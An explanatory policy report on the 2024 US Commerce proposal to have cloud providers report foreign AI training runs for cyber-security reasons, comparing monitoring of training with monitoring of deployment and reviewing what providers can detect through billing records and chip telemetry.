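# Monitoring AI training on cloud platforms or monitoring deployment: which serves cyber-security

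## The 2024 US cloud proposal and the objection to it

Before an AI model can help in a cyberattack, someone must train it and someone, perhaps a different person, must deploy it. A government worried about such attacks could monitor either stage. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed monitoring training by requiring American companies that rent out computers to tell the department when a foreign customer used them to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Three months later, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked why the department wanted to monitor the training of such models rather than their deployment.

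### Training, deployment and rented computers

The AI models at issue consist mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which software combines with an input, such as a question or a piece of computer code, to produce an output. Training is the long computation that sets the weights. The computer processes a large amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations, which are single arithmetic steps. After training, anyone who has the weights can run the model to get answers or actions from it, which is called inference. A finished model can also undergo fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on new data.

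Deployment means putting a finished model to use, on anyone's machines and for any purpose. How easily it can be monitored depends largely on whether the developer releases the model as a hosted service or lets others download its weights. Users of a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, reach it only through a company's servers, so the company can log and refuse their requests. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, where anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without the developer's involvement.

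Many people rent the hardware they need for training and inference. Companies that rent out computers are cloud providers, which Commerce calls Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers. The customer typically controls the operating system and programs, while the provider controls the physical machines. Commerce defines the category broadly to include small portions of a shared server, whole physical machines, free trials, and proxy services, which pass internet traffic along on a customer's behalf.

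### What Commerce proposed

The proposal's legal basis predates the concern with AI. In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. On 19 January 2021 President Trump built on that declaration with Executive Order 13984, directing the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

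The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, gave the reasons in its eventual proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign attackers had rented American servers to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure, then moved to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through resellers abroad, who might keep no record of their customers' identities. Commerce had asked for public views in September 2021 and received 21 comments.

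President Biden added AI requirements in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose rules requiring reports on foreign training runs, and section 4.2(d) required it to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. The bureau combined all of this in one proposal, which it published on 29 January 2024 with comments due by 29 April.

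Most of the proposal deals with customer identification. Each American provider would keep a written programme for identifying its customers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security compared to existing "know your customer" duties in other industries. A foreign customer would have to give a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses it used to access the account. The provider would verify the identity of the customer and of any foreign individual who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25 per cent of it. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Once a provider had established that a customer and all its owners were American, the rules would no longer apply to the account.

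Foreign resellers would have to run programmes to the same standard, and a provider would have 30 days to drop a reseller it knew had not fixed its failings. Providers with strong anti-abuse programmes of their own could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

The special measures deal with accounts that people have already abused. If a foreign person showed a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, the Secretary of Commerce could forbid providers to serve that person or set conditions on the service. The Secretary could apply the same measures to a whole foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there obtained American cloud services for attacks or offered them to attackers. A measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension.

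The identity checks and the special measures would apply whether or not a customer used AI. A foreign hacker who rented a server to run a downloaded model would therefore be subject to both.

### The training reports

The duty to report would arise when a provider had "knowledge" of a "covered transaction". A transaction counts as covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and if it "results or could result in" the training of a large model with certain capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four worked examples:

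- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of credits for computing time, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend the credits on training a qualifying model.
- An American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The planned model does not qualify, but changes to the training procedure, or new insight into the model's capabilities, give the company reason to believe that the result will. The transaction becomes reportable partway through.
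- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report it.

"Knowledge" means what it does in US export regulations. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that it covers actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, which an official can infer from wilful blindness, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately not looking. Each year the provider would also have to describe to the department the tools it used to detect relevant training runs, though the bureau let it choose them.

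The least settled part of the proposal is which models it covers. Under the bureau's definition, a model must meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and it must also have capabilities that could aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. The bureau adopted Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or that someone could easily modify to do so. The relevant capabilities it lists include discovering software vulnerabilities, selecting targets, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and spreading disinformation. The bureau left the precise conditions to later interpretive rules, which might include a compute threshold, an amount of computing above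 which the duty would apply.

The definition depends on what a model could do, regardless of the customer's purpose, so it could cover a foreign university training a general-purpose model as easily as a criminal group. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought it too broad because, by their reading, any model that can write computer code has the "potential capabilities" in question, and most recent language models can write code.

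A provider would have 15 days to report, counted from the transaction or from the day it learned of it. For a customer of a foreign reseller, the reseller would report to the provider, and the provider would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report itself would contain:

- the customer's identity, with the same particulars of address, payment and internet use that the identity checks call for;
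- the estimated number of operations in the training run, and its expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- the arrangements for storing the weights securely and controlling access to them, and any incident in the previous four years in which someone had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

Nothing on this list covers what the customer plans to do with the finished model or where it will run. The bureau could ask follow-up questions about any activity or risk involving national security, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

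The bureau defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition sets no minimum size, so it includes fine-tuning. Whether a provider would have had to report a given fine-tuning run would have depended on technical conditions that the bureau had yet to write. The definition excludes inference. The proposed regulation covers only training, although the bureau's discussion of penalties described the offence as failing to report a transaction that might lead to a customer "obtaining or using" a qualifying model. A foreign customer that rented machines only to run a finished model would have had to prove its identity, but nobody would have had to report the model.

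### CSET's objection

Feldgoise and Dohmen submitted their comment on the last day of the comment period. They accepted the bureau's case for identity checks, which rests on a clear threat model, that is, a statement of who might attack, by what steps, and where someone could stop them. Attackers exploit lax registration to rent servers, and the lack of records then hampers the police. For the training reports they found no such statement. The bureau had written that foreign attackers could use rented computers to train models that would "assist or automate" their work, and that this raised concern about who the customers were. It had not explained why training was the stage to watch. Set out in steps, their argument is this:

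1. The harm that a large dual-use model causes depends largely on how people use it.
2. Nobody can know how people will use a model until someone deploys it.
3. A foreign attacker need not train a model, because an existing open-weight model is there to deploy.
4. Therefore, if it is technologically feasible, the bureau may be able to target malicious cyber activity more precisely by identifying deployments of dual-use models on cloud platforms.

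Steps 1 and 2 concern what a provider's report could reveal. The provider files it before the model is used, and that use is what matters most. Step 3 concerns who would appear in the reports, since an attacker who downloads a model has no training run to disclose. Someone could accept either point and reject the other. To illustrate step 3, Feldgoise and Dohmen cited a press report, which drew on the security firm CrowdStrike, that cybercriminals had recently used Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

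The critics granted that the inputs to a training run can reveal a potential for harm. They wrote that harms "largely" depend on use, which allows that earlier stages may matter too. With the phrase "if it's technologically feasible", they left open whether a cloud provider can tell that a customer is running a dual-use model. Their conclusion covers only deployments on cloud platforms, and they made no claim about attackers who own their hardware.

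They asked the bureau to explain its focus on training, not to replace one kind of monitoring with the other. If the bureau meant to keep that focus, they wanted it to describe the link between training and cyberattacks in more detail, so that companies could match their checks to the danger the government had in mind. If the bureau was also concerned about other dangers, they wanted it to name them.

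Elsewhere in the comment, however, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported customer identification. They called it "an important and appropriate first step" towards both of the bureau's aims, because a provider needs to know its customers to find either people who launch attacks or people who train models to assist in attacks. They conceded that it would not stop every abuse. They advised the bureau to go ahead with identity checks alone, refine them with the providers, and hold back the training reports until allied governments had agreed to similar rules.

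### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the training reports lost their mandate before the bureau had made the requirement final. His own earlier order, Order 13984, remained in force. In a notice of 24 March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), he continued the emergency declared in 2015 and listed Order 13984 among the steps presidents had taken under it, recording only Order 14110 as revoked.

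A presidential order therefore still supports customer identification and the special measures, but not the training reports or the express instruction on foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally cited the emergency statutes and Order 13984 as legal authority for the proposal and omitted the revoked Order 14110, so a lawyer might argue that the whole text can stand without it. But the bureau's own explanation bases the training reports on Order 14110 alone, and it describes Order 13984 as conferring powers over identity checks, records and access to accounts.

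It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally ended the rulemaking. Searches of the Federal Register turn up neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted, but its entry relies on a copy of the text from March 2025.

The cloud proposal is absent from two summaries of the department's regulatory agenda, including their sections on completed and withdrawn rules. The agenda is a periodic list of rules in preparation and rules recently completed. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the trade-related entries in the spring 2025 edition in *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, and those in the latest edition in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026). The latest edition, introduced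 in the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, covers activity expected between November 2025 and October 2026. The 2025 summary does include a planned rule on cloud computing, but that rule concerns services supplied by companies under the control of foreign adversaries.

The firm picked out only rules that affect international trade, so an omission from its summaries is weak evidence. On the available record, the proposal is most likely still formally pending in December 2026, with nobody at Commerce taking it forward. On 15 November 2026, Commerce announced a separate interim rule on remote access to advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That rule extends export restrictions to computing that customers rent through data centres in third countries.

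## The cyber-security goals that monitoring could serve

Whether a government should monitor training or deployment depends on what it wants the monitoring to achieve. "Preventing cyberattacks" is too vague to settle this, because a government can act against an attack at several stages and needs different information at each. Most of the aims that officials and their critics have had in mind fall under four goals. Warning means learning that a dangerous capability is coming before attackers have it. Denial means keeping that capability from attackers. Detection means noticing an attack in time to stop it. Attribution means working out afterwards who was responsible.

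### What each goal requires

To give warning, an observer must know what a model will be able to do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in widely used software. This information concerns the model and its developer, who may be innocent, since attackers could steal the weights or download them after release. The warning must also come early enough for defenders to use it, and a month's notice is of limited value if repairs take three months.

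Order 14110 suggests what information a warning requires. Section 4.2(a) required companies developing dual-use foundation models to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). These tests were to include discovering software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Section 4.2(c), on foreign cloud customers, required cloud providers to report only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and let the Secretary of Commerce require more. The additions that Commerce proposed did not include test results. Officials could therefore have learned what a model could do from the developers' reports, but with only the cloud providers' reports, which would have given its size, they would have had to guess or ask.

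Warning can also come after training. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 set up a framework to give the federal government early access to the most advanced models. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, links the order to the appearance of two models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order also provides for a clearinghouse for information on AI and cyber-security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the clearinghouse could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure if its information is timely and operators can act on it.

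To deny attackers access to computers, weights or a hosted model, the observer must first judge whether the person asking is an attacker or likely to supply one. CSET separated this judgement from the technical ones in an earlier comment on chip export rules. It said the Commerce Department would have to decide how to identify a large model in development and how to tell whether it had capabilities of concern, and then whether to act, given the characteristics of the model and its end user.

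A training run allows a little more time for denial, because the customer cannot use the model elsewhere until the weights leave the rented machines. But the proposal gave providers 15 days to report and did not require them to delay the run in the meantime. Until the Secretary set other conditions, Order 14110 applied to models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about eleven and a half days. This is only a rough guide, because real runs fall well short of the theoretical speed and larger clusters work faster. A provider that reported as soon as the customer signed the contract might have given notice before the run started, but one that discovered the run after it had begun could have met the deadline with the training already over.

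The government would then have needed a power to act on the report. The special measures allow action against a particular person only if that person has shown a pattern of abuse, which a customer training its first model might not have done. Without that pattern, the Secretary could have reached the customer only through measures against its whole jurisdiction, and only if a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for attacks or supplying them to attackers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, either kind of measure would take effect only 30 days after the Secretary published a determination. The proposal also allowed the department, after assessing a provider's compliance, to recommend steps against the risk that a foreigner would train a model of concern on the provider's machines, or to review the transaction under its existing powers over technology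 dealings. The bureau would decide when and how to make these assessments.

Detection requires the observer to know what a customer is doing now. The observer has to recognise the attack, establish that the target's owner has not agreed to it, and cut off the account before the attacker succeeds. The closest provision in the proposal is the anti-abuse programme that could exempt a provider from identity checks. The provider would look for "red flags", meaning patterns or specific activities that indicate a possible attack, and might respond by suspending the account or calling the police. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology wanted Commerce to make such programmes the normal route and identity checks the fallback, because it thought the programmes were more likely to make cloud services inhospitable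 to attackers over the long term.

Attribution begins after the attack, when investigators need to connect an account with a real person, using payment details, IP addresses and access times. They have more time than a defender, but only while the records survive, which is why the bureau wanted providers to keep them for two years. The purposes stated in section 4.2(c) of Order 14110, more record-keeping on foreign transactions and help for investigators, also fall under attribution. Much of the proposed training report fits those purposes poorly, because the number of operations in a training run, unlike a customer's payment details, can hardly help the police find a suspect. Attribution also matters for prosecution. Order 14409 directs the Department of Justice to give priority to cases against criminals who use AI to access or damage computers without authorisation, according to the Center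 for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy*.

Successful attribution may also deter cybercriminals. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* explains that demanding personal data at registration may put them off, because they do not want anyone to connect them with their activities. Such identity checks keep criminals away through the threat of attribution, so they work only on people who expect to be exposed.

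### A clear threat model for customer identification

Identity checks are meant to counter attackers who rent servers briefly, then move on and, according to Order 13984, "destroy evidence of their prior activities". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* adds that renting a server in the United States makes foreign traffic look domestic, and that criminals trade in stolen login details, often for dormant accounts. Registration is the point to intervene because the provider can still ask who the customer is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) understood the checks as a way to help the police obtain information (attribution) and to make American services harder to misuse (denial).

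The threat model is clear, but the remedy may not work. In September 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include the hosting and cloud companies that would have borne the cost, relied heavily on this finding. It added that nobody had reliable data on which cloud services attackers used or how much harm resulted. The Institute for Security and Technology expected attackers to recruit Americans as front men or invent American identities, and thought the checks would be a "mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors". The US-China Business Council similarly said that state-supported groups are the most likely to succeed in passing as Americans.

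These objections are strongest against denial. They are weaker against attribution, because the police can question a front man and even a false account may leave a payment trail. They also suggest that identity checks would do more against ordinary criminals than against governments, which have the most money for a large training run.

### One sentence on training

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reason for monitoring training in a single sentence of the proposal's background section. It said that the prospect of foreign attackers using rented computers "to train large AI models that can assist or automate" their attacks had raised "considerable concern about the identities of entities that transact with providers". Feldgoise and Dohmen complained that the proposal "does not explain this objective or the underlying threat model".

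The complaint is fair. The sentence names an attacker and one thing the attacker might do, but it doesn't explain why the attacker would train a model when others are available, or how a report would help anyone prevent the attack that followed. Its stated concern is the customer's identity, which the identity checks would already have established. The rest of the training report, such as the number of operations and the type of chip, therefore has no stated purpose.

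The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), gave no more detail. It described the aim as better detection and prevention of foreign attacks, and mentioned AI training only as one way attackers might use American cloud services.

The policy may have had other purposes. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, interpreted it as an attempt to solve three problems: hacking from American servers, Chinese companies renting advanced chips that export controls stopped them from buying, and the wider dangers of advanced AI. The second would explain why the bureau wanted to know the type of chip. But this is their interpretation, and even if the rule made sense as a way to support chip controls, it would still need a separate justification as a defence against cyberattacks.

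Suppose a foreign government wants a model that is better at hacking than any it can download, but lacks the chips to train one at home. It rents American machines through a company that hides its involvement, trains the model, removes the weights and attacks from somewhere else. A report from the cloud provider could be useful between the signing of the contract and the removal of the weights, and perhaps afterwards as a warning to defenders. This argument depends on whether such governments exist, whether they would choose American machines, and whether a provider could recognise what they were doing.

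### Four test cases

That imagined government is the first of four cases for testing the two kinds of monitoring. All four are invented, though criminals really have used downloaded models.

- A state laboratory rents a large number of AI chips from an American provider for several weeks and trains its own attack model. It then copies the weights to machines at home and launches its attacks from there.
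- A criminal group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a few rented servers, using it to find and break into badly protected companies. It trains nothing, and abandons the servers after a few days.
- An intruder opens or buys an account with a company that offers a hosted model, and has the model help break into a business. The intruder rents no AI chips and never possesses the weights.
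- A security firm breaks into a client's network at the client's request, to find the weaknesses before an attacker does. It uses the same model and the same programs as the criminal group.

The security firm is included as an example because monitoring can fail by raising false alarms as well as by missing attacks. Order 13984 defines malicious activity as attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them, unless they are "authorized by or in accordance with United States law". The firm's commands may be identical to the criminals', so an observer who sees only the commands cannot tell them apart. The difference is the client's permission, which may exist only in a contract that neither the cloud provider nor the model's developer has seen.

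The table lists what an observer would need to know in each case. "T" marks the places where a report on training could matter, assuming a provider could produce it and a government could act on it in time.

| Case | Warning | Denial | Detection | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | T: what the new model will be able to do | T: who is behind the customer, before the weights leave | What the attacking machines are doing | T: who trained the model used in the attack |
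| Criminal group | T, for the original developer's run: what the model can do, before its release | Who is downloading the model or renting the servers | What the rented servers are doing | Who rented the servers |
| Intruder | T, for the original developer's run: what the model can do, before the company offers it | Who is opening the account | What the user is asking the model to do | Who controlled the account |
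| Security firm | No attack to warn of | Whether the firm is genuine, so that it keeps its access | Whether the target's owner has agreed | No attacker to find |

For the criminal group and the intruder, someone else did the relevant training, which may have ended months earlier. Commerce would have received a cloud provider's report on that training only if the developer was foreign and had used an American provider or its reseller. The proposed cloud reports would not have covered the training of Llama 2, the downloaded model in Feldgoise and Dohmen's example, because Meta is an American company. Order 14110's separate duty on developers applied to American companies whose models were large enough.

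In the laboratory's case, the mark for attribution is the weakest. A record of who trained a model could help investigators only after they had connected an attack with that model, perhaps by recovering a copy of it. Detection has no mark because a training report contains nothing about later use. The report might put the laboratory on a watch list, but that would help only if the laboratory attacked from accounts that investigators could link to it.

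If a foreign security firm used American machines to train its own model for authorised tests, the provider would report the same kinds of facts about the firm as about the state laboratory. Commerce would learn that two customers had carried out large training runs, but would have to find out by other means which of them intended to attack anyone.

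## What a cloud provider can see of a training run

A provider can report a training run only if it can recognise one. The customer controls the software on the rented machines and normally expects the provider not to look at it, so the provider has to rely on what it learns in the ordinary course of business. From that it can usually estimate how much computing a customer has used, and often tell whether the customer was training a model, but it can learn very little about the customer's purpose.

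### Where the idea came from

Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in the same month that President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. They credited earlier versions to Microsoft and to other AI researchers. They based the scheme on banking, where American law requires institutions to verify their customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. A cloud provider would do something similar for any customer whose computing passed a threshold. They suggested setting the threshold initially at about the amount of computing used for the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have qualified, and a developer that could spend an estimated $50 million on training could afford to comply.

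Egan and Heim were less concerned with stopping cyberattacks than with closing a gap in export controls, which prevented Chinese organisations from buying advanced AI chips but not from renting them, and with alerting the government to sudden advances in AI. They accepted that their threshold would miss less advanced models, including some that "enable more targeted malicious cyber activity", and suggested handling those by other means, such as cooperation between government and industry. They also left inference out of the scheme, though they thought governments might want to oversee it later.

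This early plan for monitoring training therefore already excluded the attacker in CSET's example, who downloads a model and runs it. Commerce proposed a similar mechanism but presented it as a defence against cyberattacks, which may partly explain why its threat model was so underdeveloped.

Banking also shows that companies may not follow reporting rules if regulators don't enforce them. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks followed them. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

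In March 2024, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extended the idea to four roles that a provider could play:

- As a securer, it protects weights and other valuable data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it retains information about customers and their use of its machines, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As a verifier, it checks what customers have told it, for instance whether someone who declared inference is really training a model.
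- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

The Commerce Department's training reports would have relied on record keeping and some verification. Heim and colleagues noted that enforcement was largely missing, because the special measures applied only to customers with a pattern of abuse.

### What the provider records

Heim and colleagues studied what providers know about their customers by reading the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducting six interviews with commercial providers. The table summarizes their findings.

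| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can they rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Customers can hardly alter it |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Customers could alter it, probably at a cost in performance |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers do | Customers could alter it, probably at a cost in performance |
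| The customer's code, data and training settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

Telemetry means readings of power, network traffic and chip activity, which describe the physical state of a machine without revealing the customer's data. Providers already use it to find faults and make their services more efficient, so a monitoring scheme would need little new equipment. But when customers rent whole physical machines and run all the software themselves, the provider has difficulty reading the activity of individual chips, although it still controls the network.

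Identity records are less uniform than billing records. Companies that responded to the Commerce Department's 2021 request for comments told the Bureau of Industry and Security that providers collected no standard set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

A customer's order can itself suggest a large training run. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange intermediate results, so the customer needs very fast connections between them. Someone who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on such a network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. The provider sees the request before the work begins, when it can still ask questions or refuse.

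### From the bill to a number of operations

Cloud providers charge for AI chips by the hour, and they can convert the hours on a bill into operations. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × top speed of one chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation can assume 100 per cent, which gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done. It can then narrow the estimate with telemetry. Many chips count the instructions they carry out, and a chip's memory traffic and power draw also indicate how heavily it is being used.

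Even an accurate total is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. A customer could use the same chip-hours to train one large model, to train ten small ones, or to run a finished model for paying users. The provider must therefore find out the type of job as well as the amount of computing.

### The thresholds in law

For the cloud reports, Order 14110 combined its threshold of 10²⁶ operations with conditions on the cluster. The text in the Federal Register required the cluster to have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and its machines to be in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

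By contrast, the order required developers to report a model based only on the number of operations used to train it, regardless of the cluster. Their threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order set no similar lower threshold for models that specialised in hacking.

A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, needs 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the threshold. At a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent, it needs about 29 days. At the 34 per cent that Heim and colleagues assumed for a run of this size, it would need 34 days.

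If a provider recognised the run on its first day and took the full 15 days allowed to report it, a run at 40 per cent utilisation would be about half finished by then. A cluster with five times the capacity would finish the same run in under six days.

In the same example, a cluster at the order's limit would contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Commerce made the proposal. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. The bill for 29 days' use would show roughly 69 million chip-hours, from which the provider could conclude only that the customer had carried out at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The customer would have just reached the threshold at 40 per cent utilisation, but at 34 per cent it would have carried out 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations and fallen short. Near the threshold, a provider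 would need telemetry or the customer's own figures to know whether it had to report.

The order's cluster condition was also ambiguous, because it did not specify which arithmetic to use. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer could reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with around 60,000 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, those chips have a combined maximum of about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is below the order's limit for a cluster. Cloud providers would not have had to report the run, even though it passed the threshold for operations. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about twice as fast, and the same chips would exceed the cluster limit. Commerce could have settled the point in its later rules, but President Trump revoked the order first.

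The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and remains in force. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model nevertheless poses no such risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster in the American example would reach 10²⁵ operations in less than three days, and a cluster a tenth of the size would take about 29 days.

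The European duty to notify falls on the company that places a model on the EU market, not on the cloud provider that supplied the machines. A state laboratory that kept an attack model to itself would not be placing it on that market, so it would have nothing to notify. The Commission also depends on developers to do the calculation honestly. Heim and colleagues criticised both the American order and the draft AI Act for lacking practical ways to detect violations, such as random inspections, and proposed that cloud providers check the developers' figures.

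However, a provider can count only the computing it supplies, and a customer might divide its work among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult for the most advanced models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so if a threshold were set just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers to stay below it with each one. Few companies have that much capacity to rent out. Providers could also share information about large customers, but Egan and Heim warned that American competition law might restrict this.

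The argument works only for models well above the threshold. A customer who downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it for hacking may need a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations, because the original developer has already done most of the computing. Thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to get the same results with less computing, so Egan and Heim recommended reviewing them regularly. The value of early warning also depends on how well the size of a training run predicts what the model can do.

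### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips in different ways. In inference, the chips perform a forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds two steps. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each weight contributed to the errors in the output, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, they adjust the weights accordingly. This cycle repeats, often for weeks, keeping the chips steadily busy with little traffic to the outside world. Use of the chips for public inference tends to rise and fall with demand.

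Researchers have trained programs called classifiers to recognise these patterns in telemetry. By 2022 one had reached 95 per cent accuracy in distinguishing ten designs of AI model on a research cluster. Heim and colleagues doubted that a commercial provider could count on the same accuracy, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

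Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals that Nvidia chips report without slowing down the customer's work: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. They recorded each one every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs included training, inference and other tasks such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

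The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time about whether a chip was being used for training. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other jobs. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty, so a provider with such a classifier would use hardly any of its reporting time to recognise a training run.

A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is low for an experiment but could cause problems in practice. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 large rentals, of which 20 are training runs. At the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 rentals used for something else, so most of its reports would be wrong. The provider could raise the classifier's threshold for labelling a rental as training, but it would then miss more real runs.

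Heim and colleagues proposed a procedure that would reduce this problem. The provider would first identify the few customers with enough hardware to train a very large model and ask each of them what the hardware was for. It would then use the classifier to check their answers and investigate further where the result was uncertain. The classifier would support a human inquiry, and a single classifier result would not be enough to report a customer to the US government.

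It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to the largest clusters. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of thousands. Accuracy also depended on the type of chip. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip was more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but one trained on a consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre hardware. A provider would have to test any classifier on its own equipment.

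For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update was the most distinctive part of training, because the chip mainly moves data through memory during that step, which produces a recognisable pattern in the current. Since Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, nobody yet knows how well the method works on others.

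An external probe is useful because software can misreport a chip's readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that current AI chips keep no tamper-evident record of their use, so an outsider has to trust whoever controls the machine. With an ordinary cloud customer this is a modest problem, because the provider controls the machine and has no obvious reason to deceive itself. It becomes serious when the developer owns the data centre, or has close financial ties to the provider. Heim and colleagues gave Google as an example of the first case and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example of the second. An external probe would help in both cases, but an inspector would need physical access to the hardware.

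In both experiments, deliberate disguise made the classifiers less accurate.

### The purpose of the model

A provider cannot tell from these measurements what the customer wants the model for. The state laboratory and the security firm would look alike in a training report, and they could look alike in telemetry too. If they and a software company making a coding assistant each rented 100,000 chips for a month, the provider could find the same chip-hours, network traffic and pattern of power draw for all three.

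Egan and Heim suggested that providers ask large customers for a general account of their purpose and watch for use that doesn't fit it. They conceded that such statements are difficult to verify. Telemetry could expose a customer who had promised to run a finished model but was training one instead. However, a laboratory would have no need to lie about training, because it could truthfully say that it was training a large model on computer code.

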